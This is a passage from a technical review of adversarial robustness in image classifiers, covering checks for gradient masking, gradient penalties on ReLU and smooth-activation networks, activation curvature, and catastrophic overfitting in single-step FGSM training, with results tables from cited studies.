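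A new training method from 2026 has a similar gap between losses. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, start from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and fine-tune it without adversarial examples. For images that the network gets wrong or is unsure about, their method ConjMask finds the pixels where the product of pixel value and gradient is largest, and blends random noise into them. At 8/255, the accuracies were:

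| Network and training | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit-based loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 74.57% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91% | 68.28% | 0.20% |

A robust accuracy of 77% would exceed that of the best model in Bunzel's survey of adversarially trained networks. But for at least three quarters of the test images, the cross-entropy attack misses an adversarial example for the ResNet-18 that lies within the radius.

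Zhang and colleagues say this robustness depends on the attacker's objective. They present ConjMask as a test of their theory, not as a complete defence, and say that the final network contains no mechanism for obfuscating gradients. The network still exhibits gradient masking by the definition above, which concerns whether gradients lead to the adversarial examples that exist. A network can acquire gradient masking in training without any special component.

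They then added a penalty on the variance of the logits and a term that encourages consistent outputs. The ResNet-18's accuracy rose to 43.29% under the logit-based attack and fell to 36.92% under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Both changes are what we would expect if saturation was the main cause, because the penalty keeps the logits small. Accuracy under ordinary PGD-20 was still 62.71%, although PGD-20 maximizes the same cross-entropy loss as Auto-PGD. The Auto-PGD result means that this network's robust accuracy is at most 36.92%, which is lower than the TRADES network's.

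### Checks for masking

Several simple checks compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other. If the attack expected to be weaker succeeds more often, the other must be missing adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced the standard set of checks, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives further advice on running them.

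- Compare one step with many. A multi-step attack can start with the single step and improve on it, so it should fool at least as many images. On the ballot network, FGSM beat PGD at every radius from 16/255 upwards.
- Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. An attack that is still making progress gives a loose upper bound. It also helps to plot the loss for single images, because an attack that fails to improve its objective at most steps may need a smaller step size.
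- Increase the radius up to its maximum. A larger ball contains every perturbation in the smaller one, so accuracy must not rise. At half the pixel range, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can turn every image into the same grey picture, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. One of the ballot networks had an accuracy of 0% at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255.
- Compare gradient-based attacks with gradient-free and transferred ones. An attacker with access to the network has all the information that the others have, plus the gradient. If the extra information makes the attack worse, the gradient is misleading.
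- Sample random points in the ball around images that survived the attack. An attack that searches deliberately should not miss examples that blind sampling finds.
- Change the loss. An image is misclassified when a wrong class has the highest logit, whichever loss the attacker used to get there. A large difference between cross-entropy and a logit-based loss therefore means that one of the two attacks is failing.

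*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a defended network that passes tests for gradient masking. The network's accuracy was 76.81% under one step of PGD, 44.83% under 40 steps, and 70.13% on PGD examples transferred from another model. As the radius doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, accuracy fell to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12%. It reached zero when the perturbation was unlimited. For the images that survived PGD, a search of 100,000 random points in the ball found no adversarial examples.

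Passing these checks does not make the PGD figure accurate. AutoAttack lowered the same network's accuracy from 44.83% under PGD to 39.43%. The checks can also give only a weak signal when masking is severe. On Lee and Chandrakasan's small saturated network, transferred examples lowered accuracy only slightly more than direct FGSM did (to 13.2% rather than 14.0%), but targeting a different class lowered it to 3.1%.

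AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the attacker's loss dominates the gradient and points the attack in a poor direction. According to the review, an attack designed for this problem outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The review also cites work from 2025 in which even TRADES masked gradients for some choices of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight.

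## Gradient penalties on ReLU and on smooth networks

The gradient-penalised network that Lee and Chandrakasan attacked kept almost no accuracy at 8/255, and results like this gave gradient penalties a reputation as a weak defence. That network used ReLU units, as did most image classifiers of the time. The cause could be the penalty itself, which measures the gradient only at the unperturbed image, or a poor match between the penalty and ReLU networks.

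### Early results with ReLU

Finlay and Oberman made one of the strongest early cases for gradient penalties. Let $a(x)$ be the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. An attacker has to bring this gap down to zero. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which a first-order estimate can understate the attacker's progress, over all images and all perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon$. Then no perturbation within the radius changes the predicted class if

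$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla a(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon)<a(x).$$

This resembles the bound based on $\gamma$, but $\omega$ is one number for all images and does not count errors that favour the defender. Ordinary training produces a large gap and the penalty produces a small gradient, so $\omega$ is the remaining concern.

They also worked out how curvature changes the penalty that a defender needs. The earlier derivation of the squared penalty charged the attacker $\|\delta\|^2/2c$ for a perturbation and assumed a linear loss. Suppose instead that the loss bends upward at a rate of at most $K$ everywhere. A perturbation of size $t$ then gains at most $t\|g\|_*+\tfrac12Kt^2-t^2/2c$, and the largest value of this is

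$$\frac{c}{2\,(1-cK)}\,\|g\|_*^2\qquad\text{for } c<\frac1K .$$

With $K=0$ this is the old result. At $c=1/(2K)$ the penalty weight has to be twice as large as in that result, and when $c\ge 1/K$ no weight is enough. In a ReLU network the slope jumps at every kink, so no finite $K$ exists and the argument doesn't justify any weight. A smooth network can have a finite $K$, although it may be very large. Finlay and Oberman warned that the loss of a ReLU network can rise quickly even where the gradient is small, but their main results are for ReLU networks.

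They hoped that their finite-difference penalty would keep $\omega$ small. With a step of $h$ along the gradient, the measured slope is $\|g\|+\tfrac12h\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature in that direction, so the penalty includes some curvature. But they used $h=0.01$, one fiftieth of the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. If $\kappa$ is 20 times the gradient norm, curvature adds only 10% to the measured slope, but at the full radius it adds five times the linear rise in loss. Curvature that causes most of the loss increase at the attack radius would therefore barely affect the penalty.

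On CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNeXt-34 with a penalty on the squared $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. They ran four attacks on 1,000 images, one of them gradient-free, and kept the most successful attack for each image. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
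| Gradient penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points. At 8/255, that is right for the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 leads by 12.7 points. The attacks also predate AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower. Still, 41% is well above zero, so a ReLU network can gain real robustness from a gradient penalty.

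Their ImageNet results were weaker. A ResNet-50 trained with the heavier penalty had the correct class among its top five predictions for 47.2% of images at 2/255, compared with 9.8% for an ordinary network, but for only 4.1% at 8/255. They penalised the $\ell_2$ norm here, which is the wrong norm for this attack. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison because training one took too long.

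The penalty made the CIFAR-10 networks more linear. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the estimate of $\omega$ fell from 1.80 for the ordinary network to 0.02 with a heavy $\ell_2$ penalty. Adversarial training at 8/255 also gave 0.02. With a lighter penalty, the estimate was 0.08 at a radius of 0.5 and 0.50 at a radius of 1. Doubling the radius multiplied the error by about six, whereas a purely quadratic error would have grown fourfold.

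These estimates come from random perturbations, with the same extrapolation that CLEVER uses, and they are sometimes too low. For the network with the heavier $\ell_1$ penalty, at least 44.7% of images should have been safe at 8/255 according to the bound, but only 41.3% were still correctly classified under attack.

### A penalised transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the gradient penalty in 2024 with a modern network. The Swin Transformer uses GELU, a smooth activation function that multiplies its input $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. They started from a network with ordinary pretraining and trained it for another 100 epochs on

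$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac4{255},\quad \sigma=0.225 .$$

The software divides pixel values by $\sigma \approx 0.225$ before passing them to the network, so a change of $\varepsilon$ in the image becomes a change of $\varepsilon/\sigma$ at the network's input. With equal weights, the objective would be proportional to the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss at 4/255. The chosen weights make the penalty 1.5 times as heavy as it would be with equal weights.

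The comparison is with adversarial training that uses three PGD steps, the same starting network and the best ImageNet recipe then available. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

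At 4/255, the gradient penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the training time. The gap in robust accuracy is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. It grows roughly as expected from a second-order term, which quadruples when the radius doubles, although accuracy need not be proportional to loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that adversarial training at a smaller radius might have widened the gaps at 1/255 and 2/255. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points at every radius up to 32/255.

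A heavier penalty narrows the gap but lowers clean accuracy. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the ordinary loss's weight to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Given the history of small gradients that hide adversarial examples, the evaluation matters as much as the training. Several checks speak against masking:

- PGD with 100 steps left 54% of images correctly classified, and AutoAttack left 51.58%. For a published Swin network with adversarial training, accuracy fell by a similar amount between a ten-step PGD attack and AutoAttack, from 59.25% to 56.16%.
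- Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network left 63.59% correctly classified, so the penalised network's own gradient was the better guide for an attacker.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's iterative attacks lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks, one with a different logit-based loss, lowered it by 0.08.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew.

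The targeted attacks in AutoAttack use the logits, so a saturated softmax could not have protected the network. These tests are much stronger than the one-step and transferred attacks used to support the first claims for gradient penalties.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. A PreActResNet-18 trained with a gradient penalty had 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 69.81% and 42.05%. This adversarially trained network is a weak baseline, since the wider network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has higher clean and robust accuracy. No independent group appears to have replicated the ImageNet result.

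### What changes when the activation is smooth

A Swin Transformer differs from older networks in many ways, so its success doesn't show which difference matters. To isolate the effect of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or with SiLU, which multiplies its input by the logistic function of that input. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned the altered networks for three epochs, and did the same with the original. They then trained two copies of each network for 50 epochs, one with a gradient penalty and one with adversarial training, and tested their robustness using AutoAttack with a radius of 4/255.

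| Activation | Clean, gradient penalty | Robust, gradient penalty | Clean, adversarial | Robust, adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raises robust accuracy by 1 point with adversarial training and by 23 points with the gradient penalty. On an ordinary convolutional network with GELU, the penalty comes within 3 points of adversarial training, so the result doesn't depend on the transformer design.

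The ReLU network's low score reflects a failure to train, not masking. The network classified only 17% of clean images correctly. Of those, 40% survived the attack, compared with 50% of the images that the GELU network classified correctly. Most of the difference in robust accuracy comes from the loss of clean accuracy.

A single unit shows what may go wrong. Let its output be $a\,\sigma(wx+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Its contribution to the input gradient is $aw\,\sigma'(wx+b)$. To learn how the bias $b$ affects this contribution, training computes the derivative with respect to $b$:

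$$aw\,\sigma''(wx+b).$$

For a ReLU, $\sigma''$ is zero on both sides of the kink. The computed effect of $b$ is therefore zero, although moving $b$ far enough would switch the unit off and remove its whole contribution. The penalty can still shrink the weights or make the network more confident. A weight update may also switch many units at once, which changes the input gradient in a way the computation doesn't capture. For GELU, $\sigma''$ is positive around zero, so training can lower the gradient by moving units towards their flat side while keeping the weights large enough to classify images.

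Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give essentially this reason in more general terms. The input gradient of a ReLU network is not a differentiable function of the weights, so gradient descent on a penalty that uses it may not work. Their experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not separate it from other effects of smoothness.

There is little sign that smooth activations make ordinary networks more linear. Greater linearity would be a rival explanation, since it would make the first-order estimate more accurate. Szymkowiak and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ReLU and with GELU, and measured how far random perturbations moved the features. At some distance, the features moved clearly farther than the linear prediction for 85% of test images with ReLU and 92% with GELU. The small benefit of GELU for adversarial training also counts against this explanation, since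 a more linear loss should help that method too.

The ReLU result does not show that gradient penalties fail on ReLU networks in general, because all three networks used the same penalty weight and training recipe. A lighter penalty might have improved both kinds of accuracy for the ReLU network. Finlay and Oberman trained ReLU networks without trouble, though their penalty works differently. It compares the loss at two points, so it includes the effect of any unit that switches on or off between them.

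Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse even on smooth networks if the optimiser was non-adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high, because the gradient norm changes drastically in the first epochs. They suggest this may be another reason earlier attempts were inconclusive.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

The penalised Swin network still falls 4.5 points short of adversarial training at 4/255. The obvious suspect is curvature, which the penalty doesn't measure. But at the clean image, the two robust networks are almost indistinguishable. These are averages over 3,200 ImageNet validation images:

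| Training | Gradient norm ($\ell_2$) | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about $10^6$ | about $10^4$ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

The gradient penalty reduced curvature as much as adversarial training did, although it has no curvature term. It also kept gradients small on images outside the training set, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had reason to doubt.

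With a normalised curvature of 2.15, the crossover radius, where the second-order term can equal the first, is at least $2/2.15=0.93$. An ImageNet picture here has 150,528 colour values, so an attack that moves each of them by 4/255 has a Euclidean length of 6.1, or 6.5 times the crossover radius. This assumes that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues differentiated with respect to pixel values between 0 and 1, but they do not state the scale. If they differentiated with respect to the network's rescaled input, the same perturbation has a length of 27, which is 29 times the crossover radius.

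On either scale, the attack goes far beyond the distance at which the quadratic term could exceed the linear one. On the 0-to-1 scale, over a distance of 6.1, the linear term could raise the loss by up to 1.9, given the average gradient norm, and the quadratic term could raise it by up to 14.6, given the average Hessian norm. A loss of 14.6 means the network gives the correct class a probability of less than one in a million. Yet both networks still classify more than half of the images correctly at 4/255.

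The Hessian norm is the curvature in the most curved direction, which an attacker may be unable to use. The loss could bend downward in that direction, because the norm ignores the sign. The $\ell_\infty$ box also limits how far a perturbation can move along it. If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of the Hessian, the limit is $\varepsilon\|u\|_1$. For an eigenvector spread evenly over the whole picture, this is the full 6.1. For one spread evenly over 1% of the colour values, it is 0.61, and the quadratic rise falls a hundredfold, from 14.6 to 0.15. The averages are also unreliable as estimates for a typical image. The Hessian norm of the penalised network has a standard deviation of 3.25, four times its mean, so a few images with extreme curvature account for much of the average.

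The crossover radius is nearly the same for both networks, so it can't explain why one is more robust. The difference must appear at points other than the clean image.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for it along the path from each of 1,000 images to a perturbed version made with five PGD steps at 4/255. Very close to the image, the adversarially trained network has the higher loss. Farther out, the penalised network's loss overtakes it. The gradient norms start out nearly equal and grow a good deal in both networks, but faster in the penalised one, whose normalised curvature jumps a short distance from the image. The rise in loss is the slope in the direction of travel, added up over the path:

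$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)=\int_0^1\nabla\ell(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt .$$

If two networks start with the same gradient, the one whose gradient grows faster along the path can reach a higher loss at the end of it. The curvature estimates along the path are rough because they use only two steps of power iteration, but the loss and the gradient norm don't require this approximation and show the same pattern.

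The ELLE error, which compares the loss with a straight-line interpolation at random points in the box, shows the same pattern. It averaged $1.9\times10^{-5}$ for the penalised network, $0.8\times10^{-5}$ for the adversarially trained one and $3.6\times10^{-3}$ for an ordinary network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network has in a sense overfitted to clean images, because its geometry is like a robust network's at those images, where training measured it, but less so elsewhere.

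If so, penalising the gradient at other points should help, and the choice of points should matter. Fine-tuning for ten epochs with the penalty applied at randomly perturbed images raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. This small gain is unsurprising, because random noise seldom points in an adversarial direction. Penalising the gradient at adversarial examples gave 56.49%, but that run started from the adversarially trained network, which already had 56.12%.

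Networks with the same average gradient norm may also differ in which images have large gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues separated the images by whether the network classified them correctly without an attack. The adversarially trained network had large gradients on nearly all the images it misclassified, while the network with the heavier penalty had small gradients on many of its own errors. A gradient penalty favors small gradients on every image, including those the network misclassifies without an attack, where small gradients don't improve robust accuracy. If two networks have the same average, the one with larger gradients on its errors must have smaller gradients on the images it classifies correctly.

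Robust networks differ from ordinary ones in where the gradient is large, as well as in its size. In both robust Swin networks, the gradient is largest along the edges of objects, with a correlation of about 0.57 between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength. In the ordinary network the correlation is −0.44. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another network to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image, without penalising the gradient's size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 62% of the accuracy from adversarial training. This does not show that direction matters independently of size, because training for one can change the other. Two variants of the method failed, including one that aligned only the absolute values, where the network learned gradients that followed the edges but flipped sign from pixel to pixel.

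### How sharply an activation should bend

Even if smooth activations help, the smoothest may not help most. The evidence on this comes from adversarial training and is not straightforward.

The link between the activation function and input-space curvature is easy to see in a network with one hidden layer and output $w_2\cdot\sigma(W_1x)$. Its input Hessian is

$$W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1x)\odot w_2\big)\,W_1,$$

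where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For fixed weights, halving $\sigma''$ halves the Hessian. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, checked this on deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18 on PGD examples with several smooth activations, and the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian was indeed larger for activations with a larger maximum second derivative.

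The effect on robust accuracy appeared mostly in the training images. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. LiSHT is the function $z\tanh z$, and the last column gives test accuracy at the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training images, end | Test images, end | Test images, best point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
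| ReLU | infinite | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test accuracy is 7 points with SiLU, 33 with ReLU and 45 with LiSHT. SiLU's gap is smaller because its training accuracy is lower, while test accuracy hardly changes. Low curvature prevents *robust overfitting*, the decline in robustness on test images late in adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, SiLU reaches 24.29% at the end of training, compared with 18.81% for ReLU. Stopping at the best point removes this advantage, with 25.82% for SiLU and 25.91% for ReLU.

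LiSHT overfits more than ReLU even though its second derivative is finite. Its slope goes from −1 to 1, which is twice the change in a ReLU's slope. Over distances much longer than the bend, the total change in slope matters as well as its abruptness. Singla and colleagues found the same with leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of $k$ instead of 0 for negative inputs. Raising $k$ from 0 to 0.5 halves the change in slope without smoothing the kink, and this cut the gap from 33 points to 4. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't need smoothness to get this benefit. This probably doesn't apply to gradient penalties, because a leaky ReLU still has a second derivative of zero on both sides of its kink.

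They also varied the sharpness of a single activation function, $z$ times the logistic function of $\beta z$. The largest second derivative of this activation is $\beta/2$. Robust test accuracy at the end of training rose from 45.24% at $\beta=0.5$ to 48.91% at $\beta=1$, 49.92% at $\beta=4$ and 50.63% at $\beta=10$. An activation that bends too gently is close to a straight line, which reduces the network's ability to fit the data.

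Five years later, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) ran a much finer sweep in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. They used adversarial training on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with three families of smooth functions at many levels of sharpness. One family was based on softplus, one was identical to the function above, and one had a more complicated bend. At the same sharpness setting, different families gave quite different accuracies under AutoAttack. When accuracy was plotted against the largest second derivative, the three curves nearly coincided for values below 15, with a peak between 4 and 10. The peak was in the same range for a wider network, for three methods of adversarial training and for CIFAR-100. The best $\beta$ in the sweep of Singla and colleagues corresponds to a second derivative of 5, which is also in this range.

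At a second derivative of 7, the best of these functions reached 54.79% robust accuracy, compared with 51.69% for GELU and 51.37% for ReLU. It also had the highest clean accuracy. Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and picked the best of many, so the 3-point gain is probably slightly too high, and the agreement between the three families is better evidence than any single score.

Their explanation is less convincing than the measurement. They attribute the peak to the sharpness of the loss as a function of the *weights*, which they summarise by the diagonal of the weight Hessian. This quantity is indeed lowest when the second derivative is between 4 and 10, but they measured it on networks with ordinary training, not on the adversarially trained networks whose robustness they are trying to explain. It is also a poor guide to input-space curvature, which adversarial training moves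 in the opposite direction. Even Mehrpanah and colleagues, who argue for a link, accept that controlling weight curvature does not automatically give stable input gradients.

The range from 4 to 10 is not universal either, because it depends on the typical size of a unit's input. For the softplus family and the function above, doubling the weights into a unit has the same effect as doubling both the activation's sharpness and its output, so a network can partly undo any choice of activation by rescaling its weights. Normalisation layers hold the input size roughly fixed in the networks that Yu and colleagues tested.

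GELU and SiLU, the activations that made gradient penalties work on ResNet-50, have second derivatives of at most 0.80 and 0.5, well below this range. A sharper function might help a gradient penalty as it helps adversarial training, by giving the network more freedom to fit the data. It might also hurt, because $\sigma''$ would be nonzero only for inputs very close to the bend, so fewer units at a time would contribute information to the penalty.

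## Single-step adversarial training and its sudden collapse

A gradient penalty takes its whole estimate of the worst-case loss from the clean image. Training on FGSM examples uses the same linear model, but only to choose a direction. Write $p=\mathrm{sign}(g)$ for the signs of the input gradient, so that $p\cdot g=\|g\|_1$. The two methods then minimise

$$\underbrace{\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,p\cdot g}_{\text{gradient penalty}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\ell(x+\varepsilon p)}_{\text{FGSM training}} .$$

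The first expression is the linear model's prediction for the loss at one corner of the box, and the second is the true loss at that corner. FGSM training therefore includes curvature and all higher-order terms, but only at the point where the linear model is highest. If each entry of the gradient keeps its sign across the whole box, that corner is the worst point. If not, the loss there is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and training can reduce the loss at that corner without reducing the maximum.

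Let $s$ be the fraction of the full FGSM step, and suppose that the loss along the step is

$$\ell(s)=0.1+8s-8s^2 .$$

At $s=1$ the loss is 0.1, the same as at the clean image, so FGSM training has almost nothing to correct. At $s=0.5$ the loss is 2.1, well above the 0.69 at which errors become possible. A gradient penalty would add 8 to the objective for this image, because the slope at $s=0$ is 8. In the opposite case, when the loss is flat at the image and rises near the corner, the penalty fails and FGSM training works.

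### Robustness lost within an epoch

Researchers long regarded FGSM training as ineffective. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work for a while and then fail abruptly: partway through training, accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images. They named this *catastrophic overfitting*. Their remedy was to start at a random point in the box, take one step of size $\alpha$ from there, and clip the result back into the box. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts:

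| Training | Clean | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with early stopping | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

A step of 16/255 always ends at a corner of the box, and the collapse returns. With the smaller steps, FGSM training reached 45% robust accuracy in 6 minutes on one graphics processor. Seven-step PGD training with the same general speed-ups took 17 minutes, so FGSM saves far less time than a comparison with the original PGD recipe's 80 hours suggests.

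Tramèr and colleagues had already described degenerate solutions of single-step training in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018). In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion credit them with observing that the FGSM and PGD directions stop aligning, and report seeing the same when a ResNet-18 collapsed during training. Around epoch 23, the network's test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the average loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single step had been solving the inner maximisation well.

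The jump in FGSM accuracy suggests what happened. The network did not remove its adversarial examples. It bent the loss so that the one point on which it trained became harmless, as in the example above. This is a case of gradient masking, and it fits the very large values of $\gamma$ that Qin and colleagues measured after training with one or two attack steps. (Two steps need not fail, however. With a different learning-rate schedule and a step of half the radius, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two-step PGD at 8/255.)

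### Why a random start helps

Adversarial training does not need examples from the interior of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with ten-step PGD and pushed every finished perturbation to a corner, and robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. This result counts against Wong and colleagues' explanation that the random start helps by varying the training examples, which otherwise all lie at corners.

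Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a step of $\alpha$ from a uniformly random point, followed by clipping, the average squared length is

$$d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

With $\alpha=1.25\,\varepsilon$, the typical perturbation from a random start is 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step. The quadratic part of the linearisation error scales with the squared length, so it falls by about a fifth. If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well. It did about as well with early stopping, where robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35% for a step of 7/255 from the clean image and 45.60% for the random start, compared with 36.35% for the full step.

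Perturbation length alone cannot explain the collapse, though. N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, adds noise of up to twice the radius before the step and does not clip the result to the box. Its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as an FGSM step, yet it avoids the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues raise this objection in *SORA* and argue that the important factor is variety in perturbation size. The corner experiment does not refute them, because PGD chooses its corner over many steps and so depends less on variety.

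A random start only raises the radius at which FGSM training collapses. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training works up to a radius of 6/255. With a random start, it works up to 9/255, but robust accuracy is 0% at 10/255.

### Penalising a gradient that turns

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how nearly constant the gradient is across the box by *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point nearby:

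$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big),\qquad \eta\ \text{uniform in the box}.$$

The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 if they are nearly orthogonal. In the ResNet-18 it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. Random noise is a mild test, because in 3,072 dimensions it moves the image along the FGSM direction by only about 1% of an FGSM step. The fall therefore means that the gradient changes direction sharply when the image moves in almost any direction, not just that the loss has a dip at the training point.

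The collapse can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, so small random changes switched on many of its ReLU units. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks, so they looked for a more general remedy.

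That remedy, *GradAlign*, adds a penalty on misalignment to the FGSM loss:

$$\ell(x+\varepsilon p)+\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big).$$

Unlike a gradient penalty or CURE, GradAlign does not depend on the gradient's length. It keeps the gradient's direction stable, while the FGSM loss penalizes large slopes. GradAlign needs double backpropagation, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

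GradAlign helps mainly at larger radii. Up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, all the methods that Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared were almost equally robust. As the radius grew, the other fast methods collapsed one after another, including two-step PGD. GradAlign did not collapse at any radius up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. Early stopping was a poor substitute, leaving random-start FGSM with 22.24% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

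On ImageNet, by contrast, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, random-start FGSM failed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the usual order. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat the ImageNet runs with several random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

### A cheaper linearity penalty

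Rocamora and colleagues (2024) designed ELLE, which estimates linearity from three loss values, as a training penalty that avoids double backpropagation. For random points $x_a$ and $x_b$ in the box and a random number $t$ between 0 and 1, Teymourian and colleagues give the penalty as

$$\Big(\ell(x_c)-(1-t)\,\ell(x_a)-t\,\ell(x_b)\Big)^2,\qquad x_c=(1-t)\,x_a+t\,x_b .$$

For a quadratic loss, the expression inside the brackets equals $-\tfrac12t(1-t)\,v^\top Hv$ with $v=x_b-x_a$. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature along random directions and, unlike LLR, does not need to search for the worst point.

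The saving comes with less reliable training. Rocamora and colleagues recommend penalty weights between 4,000 and 20,000, but on a WideResNet such weights often caused numerical overflow and ruined training. Even with a weight of 1,000, ELLE failed in some runs on that network, and its robust accuracy averaged 16.9% with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. ELLE also took twice as long and used three times as much memory as SORA, the adaptive-step method that Teymourian and colleagues propose.

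### Accuracy that rises with the radius

For an ordinary network, accuracy under FGSM falls as the radius grows. Teymourian and colleagues found that this is no longer so after a collapse. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it at other radii:

| Radius of the attack | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
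| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% |

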